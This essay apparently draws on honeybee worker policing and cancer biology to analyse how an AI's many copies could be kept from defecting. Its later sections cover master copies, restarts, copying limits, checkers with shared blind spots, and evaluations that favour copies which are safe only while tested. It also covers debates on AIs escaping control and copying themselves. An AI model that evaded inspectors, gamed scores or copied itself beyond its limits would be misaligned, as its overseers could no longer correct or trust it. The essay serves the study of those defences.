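*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) estimates that policing eliminates about 99 percent of the male eggs laid by workers in ordinary colonies, since workers lay about 7 percent of male eggs but are the mothers of only 0.1 percent of adult males.

### Why so few workers try

A worker whose egg is eaten can lay another. But if nearly all worker-laid eggs are eaten, a worker may pass on more of her genes by working than by laying. Knowing how many workers would lay without this policing helps show how much difference it makes.

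Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, describe a model in which laying workers do no other work. As more workers lay, each has less chance of replacing another male with her own son, and fewer workers are left to raise the young. In a large colony, the share of workers that lay should settle at

(1 − R) / (1 + R)

where R is the average relatedness between workers. That gives 14 percent with one father, 33 percent with two and 54 percent with ten. With clones, R is 1 and the share is zero. Family ties below that level reduce cheating, but they don't come close to explaining why so few honeybee workers lay.

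Without policing, a worker can gain far more by laying eggs than she loses by not working. Suppose a colony has 35,000 workers and ten fathers, and the queen lays male eggs as fast as 25 laying workers would. If one worker starts to lay and nobody removes her eggs, she replaces about one in 25 of the queen's sons with her own. She is more closely related to each of her sons than to the brother he replaces, by 0.25, so her gain is 0.25/25, or 0.01. Because she stops working, the colony raises 1/35,000 fewer sisters and brothers, to whom she is related by 0.3 and 0.25. Her loss is 0.55/35,000, or about 0.000016.

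If her eggs survive, a honeybee worker gains about 640 times as much from laying as she loses, so laying stops being worthwhile only if fewer than one in 640 of her eggs survives. This agrees with Wenseleers and colleagues' result that no honeybee worker should lay if policing is more than 99.8 percent effective. The threshold is lower for the European hornet, at 97.7 percent, because its colonies have only about 400 workers and each therefore makes up a larger part of the workforce.

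Policing in honeybees is estimated to remove 99 percent of worker-laid eggs, which falls short of the threshold at which laying stops being worthwhile. If one egg in 100 survives, the gain from laying is still about six times the loss. Either policing is stricter than estimated, or something else also discourages workers from laying. The queen's scent may be one such factor. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* notes that her pheromones, or chemical signals, inhibit workers' ovaries.

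*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that a smaller share of workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed more of the worker-laid eggs. This supports the idea that policing discourages workers from trying to cheat.

The effect of relatedness on egg-laying by workers depended on whether the colony had a queen. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. In queenless colonies, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, probably because policing was weaker in those species.

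About 40 percent of honeybee workers lay eggs in colonies without a queen, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 percent in colonies with one. We can't attribute the whole difference to policing, because losing the queen also removes her pheromones and leaves the workers little future to work for. The sample of ten species is also small.

### Controlling who becomes a queen

A female larva can cheat by growing into a queen when the colony needs a worker. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, about 56 percent of honeybee larvae should become queens if they could choose, but only about 0.01 percent do. Adult workers prevent this cheating by controlling the larvae's food. They raise a few larvae in large cells on a special diet and give the rest too little to become queens.

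Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* lack this control. Their queens are no bigger than their workers and grow in the same kind of closed cell, so adults can't use food to decide which larvae become queens. The model predicts that 20 percent of female larvae should become queens, and up to 20 percent do, although a colony needs only one or two new queens a year. Workers kill the surplus, but by then the colony has wasted food on them and lost the work they would have done as workers.

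In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some underfed larvae evade this control by developing into dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86 percent of the queens raised but head only 22 percent of colonies, because workers kill most of them. Wenseleers and colleagues calculate that a dwarf queen's chance of success is 4.6 percent of a normal queen's. Only 0.6 percent of larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens, so punishment may discourage cheating even when it comes late.

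### Do workers police because of relatedness?

Biologists have disagreed about how much of this behaviour relatedness explains. An early analysis of 50 species found that relatedness had no apparent effect on whether males were sons of queens or of workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a larger comparison, of 90 species, that did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14 percent of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 percent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

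But workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once, even though they are more closely related to the eggs they destroy than to the queen's sons. One explanation is that if unchecked laying reduces the colony's output enough, a worker can gain by stopping it even though she loses some closer relatives.

Evidence from the Florida carpenter ant suggests that relatedness alone does not determine whether workers police one another. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* tested workers from the same 15 colonies when each colony had 60 to 80 workers, then 200 to 300, and then more than 1,000. Workers began policing only as their colonies grew large, although growth does not change how closely the workers are related.

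Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* hardly ever lay eggs while a fertile queen is present, so they have little cheating to police. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that they may simply destroy any egg that doesn't match the type they know, rather than look for cheaters. This would work against cheaters whose eggs looked or smelled unfamiliar.

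### Anarchist bees

In rare honeybee colonies, perhaps one in 1,000 to 10,000, many of the males are workers' sons even though a queen is present. Biologists call the workers that lay these eggs anarchists. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, found that policing, in which workers remove eggs laid by other workers, fails in two ways. Workers are less likely to remove anarchists' eggs than other workers' eggs, and anarchist colonies are also less strict about all worker-laid eggs, even those laid by ordinary workers.

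Anarchist workers' eggs probably escape policing because they smell like the queen's. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that these workers make large amounts of queen-like chemicals in the gland thought to mark eggs. This disguise may be riskier for common wasp workers, because one hormone seems to control both their fertility and the chemicals on their eggs. A worker whose eggs smelled like the queen's might smell similar herself, and other workers could then recognise her as fertile.

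Anarchist bees also do slightly less work than ordinary bees, which puts their colonies at a disadvantage and may help explain why anarchists are so rare. Competition between colonies therefore limits the anarchists' advantage inside the colony, as it does for the abnormal particles in Lewontin's mould.

Other bees avoid policing without using deception. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay their eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, the queen, who would otherwise eat their eggs.

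### The Cape honeybee clone

Cheating is much more dangerous in the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, because its workers can produce daughters without mating. More than 99 percent of the eggs they lay develop into females, compared with less than 1 percent of those laid by workers of other honeybees. These daughters can lay eggs in the colony and repeat their mother's cheating, which an ordinary cheater's sons can't do. If a worker and each of her female descendants left ten laying daughters, she would have 1,000 great-granddaughters.

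In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, the African honeybee. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) describes how Cape workers entered African colonies, activated their ovaries even though a queen was present, and laid eggs that the host workers did not remove. The invaders all descended from a single worker and were nearly genetically identical.

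A Cape worker imitates a queen's chemical signals, and the host workers raise her daughters as if they were the queen's. The colony eventually loses its queen, the invaders take over, and the colony dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year and the affected area at about 275,000 square kilometres. Cape workers differ genetically in how well they dominate reproduction, so selection among the invaders would have favoured the most dominant lineage.

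Oldroyd (2002) called the clone a "social cancer" in *The Cape honeybee*. Because it spreads from host to host, it resembles the transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils more than an ordinary tumour. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* makes the same comparison and suggests that close relatives are especially good at invading because they already share the host's signals.

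A colony can also have a lasting cheater problem without being invaded by another subspecies. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, all females reproduce asexually and share the work. *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of tumours, describes a lineage of these ants that lays more eggs than the others and does little work.

Raising the Cape workers' unrelated young harmed the African bees' own colony, but the African bees failed to remove the Cape workers' eggs because they couldn't tell them from the queen's. In Cape colonies, relatedness gives workers no reason to remove each other's eggs, because a worker is as closely related to another worker's daughters as to the queen's. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs* that they do so anyway, although in another experiment one of three Cape colonies did not. They might do it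 because it makes the colony more efficient, or because they habitually destroy unfamiliar eggs.

Honeybee workers can police one another without giving up their own interests. A worker who would gain from laying an egg also gains from eating her neighbour's, so thousands of potential cheaters can keep one another in check. We can't learn this from bodies, because their cells start with almost no conflict to suppress. Policing lasts only while the workers who do it gain from it, through relatedness or a more productive colony, and can recognise which eggs to remove.

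## Which of these defences could an AI use on its own copies?

Bodies and insect colonies can only make new members from living ones. An AI can keep its original files, start every instance from them and go back to them whenever something goes wrong. This makes several biological defences much stronger in software than in animals, but it also means one faulty file can change every instance at once.

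### A master copy

The digital counterpart of an animal's germline is a protected master copy of the AI. The system starts every instance from this copy, so instances never copy one another.

Some viruses reproduce in a similar way. *Mechanisms of viral mutation* (Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap, 2016) describes two extremes. In "stamping machine" copying, a single template produces all the new genomes in an infected cell. In the other, new genomes become templates themselves, so errors build up over several rounds of copying within one cell. According to *The evolutionary dynamics of viruses*, about 93 percent of turnip mosaic virus copying uses the stamping machine method, while poliovirus mostly makes copies of copies. Some researchers think RNA viruses evolved stamping machine copying to make up for their very inaccurate copying enzymes.

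Suppose the system replaces its ten million instances every day for ten years. If it copies each new instance from an old one, the last instances are about 3,650 rounds of copying from the original, and a defect that arises early can pass through nearly all of those rounds. If it makes every instance from the master copy and deletes each instance after a day, every instance is one round from the original and can't pass a defect on to later ones.

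Animal tissues fall between these two arrangements. Producing N cells from one takes at least log₂(N) rounds of division. Derényi and Szöllősi (2017), in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*, calculated that a tissue with slowly dividing stem cells, and faster-dividing cells at each later stage, can come within two rounds of that minimum while renewing itself for life. Ten years of daily replacement takes 36.5 billion AI instances, which an ideal hierarchy could supply in about 37 rounds of copying.

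| How new instances arise | Rounds from the original to the newest instance | Most rounds through which a defect can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instances copy one another | About 3,650 | About 3,650 |
| Ideal tissue-like hierarchy | About 37 | About 36 |
| Master copy, deletion after a day | 1 | 0 |

Human blood is organised in this way. About 100,000 stem cells ultimately supply some 100 billion short-lived cells a day, according to *Constrained optimization of divisional load in hierarchically organized tissues during homeostasis*. But even a stem cell isn't a true master copy, because each division separates the two strands of its DNA and builds a new partner for each. A computer, by contrast, can read a file billions of times without changing it.

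In the earlier example, one copying in a billion produced a defector, and defectors were in the majority after about 670 daily generations. If every copy were instead made from a master and deleted after a day, the same error rate would produce about 37 defectors in ten years, and none would last more than a day. If a defector started 1,000 helpers, they would be ordinary copies, because they would also be made from the master.

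A master copy takes little storage, and machines can pass it to one another if each checks the hash. But if a new instance also receives its predecessor's working notes, a habit in those notes can still persist through 3,650 rounds.

### Restarts from a saved state

The gut lining sheds its working cells within about a week, along with most of their mutations. An AI could likewise restart its instances regularly, which would clear their contexts and give contagious messages less time to spread.

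The case for restarts is strongest if instances drift further the longer they run, as the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to do under pressure. But *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift within a conversation can level off. Suppose each exchange adds two points of drift and a tenth of the existing drift fades. Drift then settles at 20 points, and gets 90 percent of the way there in about 22 exchanges. An instance that restarts every 1,000 exchanges would spend nearly all its time around that level, so restarts would have to be much more frequent to reduce its average drift. Even infrequent restarts would stop the drift from passing to later instances, as long as no notes survived.

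The main drawback of restarting an instance is that it loses what it has learned. If an instance needs two hours to learn how a factory works, it spends about 8 percent of its time relearning when restarted once a day, and half its time when restarted every four hours. Restarts therefore suit short, self-contained jobs much better than jobs that depend on months of experience.

### Limits on lifespan and copying

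A limit on copying stops a defector lineage. If instances can still copy one another, limiting their lifespan can make matters worse, because cutting it from a week to a day lets the lineage spread seven times as fast.

Software could limit how many rounds of copying a lineage may go through, as telomeres do for cells. If the limit is three rounds and each member starts three helpers, a defector can have at most 39 descendants (3 + 9 + 27). A stricter rule would make ordinary instances sterile, like most of the body's cells, by giving them no means of starting others.

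Cancers can escape the telomere limit because every cell carries the gene for telomerase. A copying limit written in an instance's own notes would have the same weakness. If the machines that start instances keep the count instead, an accidental change inside an instance can't remove the limit. To escape it, the instance would have to deceive those machines or break into them.

A rare instance might escape both deletion and the copying limit. It would resemble the cells with several mutations that, according to *A deterministic model for the occurrence and dynamics of multiple mutations*, may persist in a tissue for a long time.

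Sterile instances also respond more slowly to new work, because they must ask for more copies instead of starting them themselves. A limit on copying doesn't stop a habit that spreads through messages.

### Central allocation of computing power

An allocator that controls the computers can control how much computing power each instance gets, much as honeybee workers control how much food each larva gets. If it gives every job a fixed number of machines, an instance with three helpers gets no more computing power than its neighbours and has to share it with the helpers.

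A fixed allowance gives easy jobs more machines than they need and hard jobs too few. The allocator could instead give more machines to instances that do well, but it would then favour anything that raises the score, such as inventing payments to make the accounts balance. Starting every new instance from a master copy greatly reduces this problem. If a bookkeeping instance earns ten helpers by cheating, the helpers are copies of the honest master rather than of the cheat, so its success doesn't make cheating more common.

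Central control also creates a single point of failure. In a bee colony, thousands of workers feed the larvae, and no cheater can take over all of them. An instance that gained control of the allocator could give itself all ten million machines.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman combined saved states, deletion and limits on copying. He was writing about emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate human brains closely enough to do people's jobs. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He compared such groups to social insects in a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

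A superorganism would save the state of one emulation, then test copies of it in staged situations and examine their software until it clearly understood their loyalties. It could then run as many copies of that state as it liked. Since experience might change a copy's values, each copy would consent to deletion after a limited time, and a fresh copy of the saved state would replace it.

Shulman thought some people would accept these terms. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one. Some might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, because other copies would continue their work. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would have a reason to encourage loyalty among them. If it created two copies and cared about both equally,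 it would want them to care about each other equally too.

He argues that competition favours such groups. If emulations are cheap to copy, employers will make more of them until each earns only enough to rent the hardware it runs on. A small advantage in productivity then decides which emulations can keep running. If an ordinary emulation earns $100 a day and pays $100 in rent, a group that is 5 percent more productive can bid the rent up to $104 and still make a profit, while ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run.

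Shulman gave several reasons why superorganisms would be more productive. They could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, and use only copies of that state for short tasks. They could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. They could also limit the number of copies of an improved worker, which would keep its wages high without patents.

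Shulman expected similar pressures between countries. Suppose a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of its own inhabitants. Self-interested individuals would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved states, so it might regard the losses as no worse than its daily deletions. He concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some form of world government controlled the competition.

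Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He observed that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small units, such as a single body or a team, but much less in large ones. He thought that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive, and that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay its way.

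Hanson also argued that relying on brief copies of one emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills, and the best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A commenter in the discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* replied to a different part of his case, pointing out that a large organisation can tolerate a few rebels if they are too weak to threaten it.

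Hanson's historical comparison is weaker than his point about merging skills. No past empire or company could replace its staff every evening with copies of one trusted employee, so their failures are limited evidence about groups that can. Merging skills would be difficult even if every copy were perfectly loyal.

Shulman's scheme has two further weaknesses. A copy consents to deletion before its values change, and a changed copy might no longer be willing, so deletion is safer if it doesn't depend on the copy's cooperation. The training experiments are riskier still, because they bring back all three of Lewontin's conditions: copies differ, the best performers become templates, and their successors inherit the differences. Competition favours superorganisms, but Shulman recognised that fierce competition could also push them to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk to their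 values.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A fresh instance of an AI doesn't need the genetic incentive that honeybee workers have to police each other, because it still has the original goal, which defectors undermine. But it must also recognise defectors, and if it is nearly identical to the instance it inspects, the same argument or forged record may fool both.

Studies of different language models suggest how serious this could be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models, drawn from more than 350, chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed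 on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. Two related models from Meta, one of which could also process images, agreed 97 percent of the time when both were wrong.

Similarity also affects how models grade one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a version of the test with known answers.

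Different models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

These studies tested models on quizzes and forecasts, and many of the models are now old. None tested whether models overlook the same defectors. But copies of one model are likely to be more alike than models from different companies, so an AI shouldn't treat reviews by ten of its instances as ten independent checks.

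Suppose five checkers each miss 10 percent of defectors. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss one defector in 100,000. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5 percent of defectors will get past them, even with 500 checkers.

Majority votes have the same limitation. Forethought proposed putting important decisions to several AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, so that the rest would outvote any one that drifted at random. But a vote can't correct an error that comes from a misleading document all the systems have read, and a vote among three systems takes three times as much computing as a single judgment. Votes work best for yes-or-no questions, but one system can propose a complicated plan and a majority can decide whether to approve it. Forethought compares this with military rules that require two people to launch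 a nuclear weapon.

Combining different kinds of checks, as the body does with p53 and T cells, helps more than adding copies of the same check. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws a similar lesson from immune systems and cybersecurity, and recommends methods that work independently. In the ten-million case, an argument that persuades a language model would not affect a simple program that counts helpers. But the program would miss an instance that does harm without starting any helpers.

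False alarms should do less harm to an AI than to an animal. If checks wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the ten million instances each day, the system loses the work those 10,000 instances have done since their last restart. A brain that lost one cell in 1,000 every day would lose about 30 percent of its cells in a year.

### Removing only the defectors that inspectors can see

Inspections also change which defectors survive. Suppose ten defectors arise per generation, and inspectors catch all but one type, which makes up 5 percent of them. If instances copy one another and each hidden defector leaves 1.1 successors on average, a lasting lineage appears about every ten generations. Hidden defectors would make up half the population after roughly 150 generations. For most of that time, the inspectors would keep catching nine or ten defectors per generation and might think the problem was under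 control.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the versions that pass an evaluation. Openly unsafe versions fail. Truly safe versions pass but may perform worse because of their restraint. Versions that are safe only during the evaluation avoid both disadvantages, so they can become more common with each round. The Avida programs that stopped copying during a test show that such behaviour can evolve without intent.

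A formula from Eicher's simulation shows how much even a good test can miss. If ρ is the correlation between how good a belief looks and how much good it does, the share of beliefs that look good but do harm is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

before any selection. With a correlation of 0.8, this is about 10 percent. Half of all beliefs look good, so if the test removes the other half, harmful beliefs make up about 20 percent of those left. The test has removed most of the harmful beliefs, but every one that remains looks good.

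Scheduled restarts don't have this problem, because they remove instances whether or not anyone suspects them. If every new instance started from a master copy and inherited no notes, the hidden type in the example would still arise about once every two generations, but it would never build up. Evading inspectors would give an instance no lasting advantage, because it would still end on schedule and leave no successors that inherit its traits.

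Inspections are still useful for stopping a defector that could do serious damage within a day. But if the AI uses their results to choose its next master copy, it again selects for copies that evade inspection.

### When the master copy has to change

An AI that never updated its master copy would become out of date, but every new instance would inherit any update it made. Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap describe the same weakness in stamping-machine viruses. An error in the first round of copying, when the virus makes its template, appears in all its offspring.

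Suppose the system updates the master copy weekly, and each update has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a harmful defect that testing misses. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such defect is about 5 percent. If one did get through, all ten million instances would have it within a day. This could harm the original goal much more than one defecting lineage would, although it would not be selection for defectors.

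The AI can reduce the risk by trying an update on a small part of the population first and keeping earlier versions to restore if needed. This works best for faults that show up quickly. A defect that appears only in rare situations could pass the trial, and if it also changed how instances judge updates, they might see no reason to restore an earlier version.

The risk also depends on how the system chooses updates. Suppose every instance submits one lesson a day, and one lesson in a million is harmful. The system then receives 70 million lessons a week, including 70 harmful ones. If it adds 100 lessons at random, the chance that any of them is harmful is only about one in 10,000. If it adds the 100 that raise scores most, and the harmful lessons raise scores by cheating, it could add all 70. A master copy stops instances from passing on their own traits, but selection can still act on the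 lessons they submit.

### The 2010 debate about adaptable subagents

In a 2010 exchange on the online forum LessWrong, commenters debated whether an AI could control its parts without sacrificing their ability to adapt. One side argued that even a singleton would face the problem employers have with employees, whose aims differ from their own. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an AI spread over great distances would need subagents that act independently. (A subagent near the closest star would wait more than eight years for the answer to a question.) Tight control would make subagents less effective, much as military units do worse if they must wait for orders, but freedom would let them act against the singleton's goals.

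The other side replied that people have this problem mainly because evolution made them selfish, and that engineers can already copy vital software with practically no errors. It argued that evolution hasn't made DNA copying perfect partly because species need mutations to adapt when conditions change. The first side answered that subagents must also adapt to unexpected conditions, so exact copying can't keep them loyal.

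The other side suggested that a singleton might accept some loss of adaptability if losing control would be worse. The first side thought the singleton would have to give up all adaptability. Its subagents would need to keep three copies of their instructions in permanent memory, wipe the rest of their memory regularly, and destroy themselves if the permanent memory failed. They could never store anything else for the long term.

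Viruses face a milder form of this trade-off. *Experimentally guided models reveal replication principles that shape the mutation distribution* explains that a stamping-machine virus copies all its offspring directly from the parent, while making copies of copies lets a virus try out many more variants. Few viruses appear to be at either extreme, which suggests that partial solutions are possible.

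Exact copying doesn't control what an instance learns after it starts, but that doesn't mean a singleton must give up all adaptability. It could let an instance adapt to a new factory during the day and erase what it learned at night, or let it learn for years but never copy itself. Either rule would sacrifice some adaptability.

### Which defences remain if instances must keep learning?

Learning weakens restarts more than it weakens the other defences, because a restart erases what a copy has learned. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems can't act competently if all of them are constantly reset. It suggests having systems that have changed less supervise the more experienced ones and block catastrophic actions, even if they can't judge every decision. For example, some copies could research a problem for a long time while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new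 design.

This protection is weaker than a restart. A supervisor with little experience may not understand what it is approving, and one that learns enough to understand may drift in the same direction. Forethought recognises that the information testers are looking for could change them, and suggests resetting both the testers and the copies they test if a few testers raise an alarm. It concludes that an institution that wanted to eliminate nearly all internal drift could more likely than not do so, but some of Forethought's proposals rely on tools for reading an AI's motives.

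Limits on copying remain much more usable, because an instance doesn't need to copy itself to learn. Like heart muscle cells, some instances could work and learn for years without copying themselves, while the system starts all new ones from the master copy. A long-lived instance might still drift and do harm, but it couldn't start a lineage. Control over computers also remains usable, as long as it stays outside the instances and doesn't let them pass on their traits because they scored well on a flawed measure.

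The hardest case is knowledge that many instances need quickly. If a bookkeeper discovers a new kind of fraud, waiting for the next weekly update may be expensive, but letting the bookkeeper send its notes directly to a million others would again let habits spread between them. The AI could send short factual reports instead of whole working histories. These would carry less of the sender's behaviour, though even a short report can mislead. An AI that can tolerate this delay and loss of detail can keep most of the protection of a master copy. If instances must freely share and inherit everything they learn, the master copy protects little more than their weights, and the AI has to rely mainly on inspectors that may share the defectors' blind spots.

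## Is cancer a good model for AI populations?

Cancer is a good model for an AI's copies only if the same process acts on both. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated how closely AI development resembles natural selection. They compare AIs with wild animals, farm animals and bacteria but hardly mention cancer, and they mostly discuss the whole AI industry rather than the copies of one AI. But two of the questions they disagree about, who controls copying and what copies inherit, also arise for the ten million instances.

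### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks illustrates the first claim with a story in which companies hand decisions to AI agents because agents are cheaper than people. After months without a serious mistake, the companies stop checking the agents' decisions. Some give their agents looser rules, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". An agent with the looser rule has more options, so it generally does better, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks argues that careful developers can't prevent this by building altruistic AIs, because selfish AIs would outcompete altruistic ones.

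Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but he doesn't expect the conditions for it to hold between AIs and humans. They might hold between copies of a single AI, which start with the same goal and are more alike than any two ants. Cooperation between copies could still break down, as it does among cells in cancer. Hendrycks's argument gives more reason to worry about AIs displacing humans than to expect an AI's copies to exploit one another.

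### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that Lewontin's three conditions are a bare minimum, and that a process can meet them and still be only faintly Darwinian. To show how, they used the "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book. Each dimension of the space is a feature that makes a process more or less like textbook natural selection.

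In a textbook case of natural selection, copying is accurate but not perfect, members vary widely, and small changes in design usually cause small changes in success. Only specialised members reproduce, and an individual's success depends more on its own features than on luck. Boudry and Friederich add that traits should pass mainly from parent to offspring, and that nobody should direct the changes. They consider deliberate direction the most important difference for AI, because engineers can predict some effects of a change and replace whole designs at once.

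They list the growth of cells in a body as a marginal case, on the grounds that a cell's survival there doesn't depend on its fitness. This is roughly true of healthy young tissue, where a cell's fate depends mostly on its position and the signals it receives. It isn't true of the oesophagus in middle age, when mutations that keep cells dividing have spread through much of the lining. A tissue can therefore become more Darwinian as mutants appear.

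An AI population can change in the same way. If every instance comes from a master copy, the population is only marginally Darwinian, but it becomes more Darwinian if the operator lets instances start helpers and give them notes.

Boudry and Friederich compare present AIs to domesticated animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because many choose their own mates. Dogs have faced harsh selection, but breeders selected against aggression towards people. Competition between AIs might likewise favour obedience if the people choosing which AIs to copy want obedient ones.

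The comparison shows that competition need not favour selfishness, but controlling reproduction is not enough to prevent it. The central allocator in the bookkeeping example had complete control over copying, but it still bred instances that invented payments because, unlike a breeder who can easily tell when a dog bites, it saw only that the accounts balanced.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

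In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. Their abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans define fitness and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They argue that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

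Their two scenarios closely match Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AIs, but they think breeding is riskier than Boudry and Friederich do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that breeding has made animals easier to control, while selecting AIs for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that engineers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence because they can only choose moves. Many AI agents can write software and use other computers, so greater ability also gives them more ways to escape control.

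The *PNAS* paper also objected that nobody controls the copying of AIs whose weights are public. Hobbyists, competitors and criminals can modify them and keep the versions they like. Boudry replied that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes led to very different dogs. That variety is a good reason to doubt that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. It is less reassuring about the worst AIs, since one careless breeder could be enough to release an AI that copies itself.

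The *PNAS* paper and Boudry also disagree about how close current methods are to an ecosystem. The paper pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The new versions can also be better at improving code, including their own. Boudry noted that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is selective breeding, but selecting agents by score can still favour those that exploit the tests.

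Boudry makes a similar argument about deception. He thinks language models produce deceptive text mostly because they continue stories in which deception makes sense. He argues that for deception to evolve, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies retrain models that deceive. But companies can only do this for deception they notice, and selection can favour evading a test, as it did in Avida.

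Boudry condensed his case into a 2026 *PNAS* commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders also selected dogs by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

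The scale of copying makes the AI case harder than dog breeding. A breeder who overlooks a rare fault gets a few bad puppies and can stop breeding from their parents. But suppose a model fails disastrously in one task per million. A test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault, yet ten million instances that each do one such task a day would together fail about ten times a day.

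The reply also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objected that the principle doesn't account for the harm of giving up a technology, and cited deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. He accepts that a stricter rule may be justified for permanent catastrophes, so this part of the dispute is largely about how likely a catastrophe is.

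### What would happen if AIs went feral?

Both sides agree that AIs reproducing freely without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects that some will eventually get loose anyway. He also accepts the *PNAS* paper's point that imperfect attempts to eradicate them would favour those hardest to eradicate, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Neither side thinks the danger requires human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

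Müller and his co-authors expect efficient self-copiers to divert resources that humans need. Boudry expects a less severe outcome, an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites assumes that a feral AI would depend on people. If it could run its own power stations and factories, it could kill people without endangering itself.

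Boudry also gives inconsistent estimates of how long dangerous traits would take to evolve. In one essay he says a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection, and in the other, millions of rounds. If AI instances copied themselves every hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years.

An escaped AI might also begin badly suited to life without people. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in the wild, but that many domesticated species have thrived there anyway. A defector among an AI's copies has less to learn than an escaped AI, because it already has computers to run on, doesn't need a drive for dominance, and only has to start too many helpers.

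### Drexler on what selection acts on

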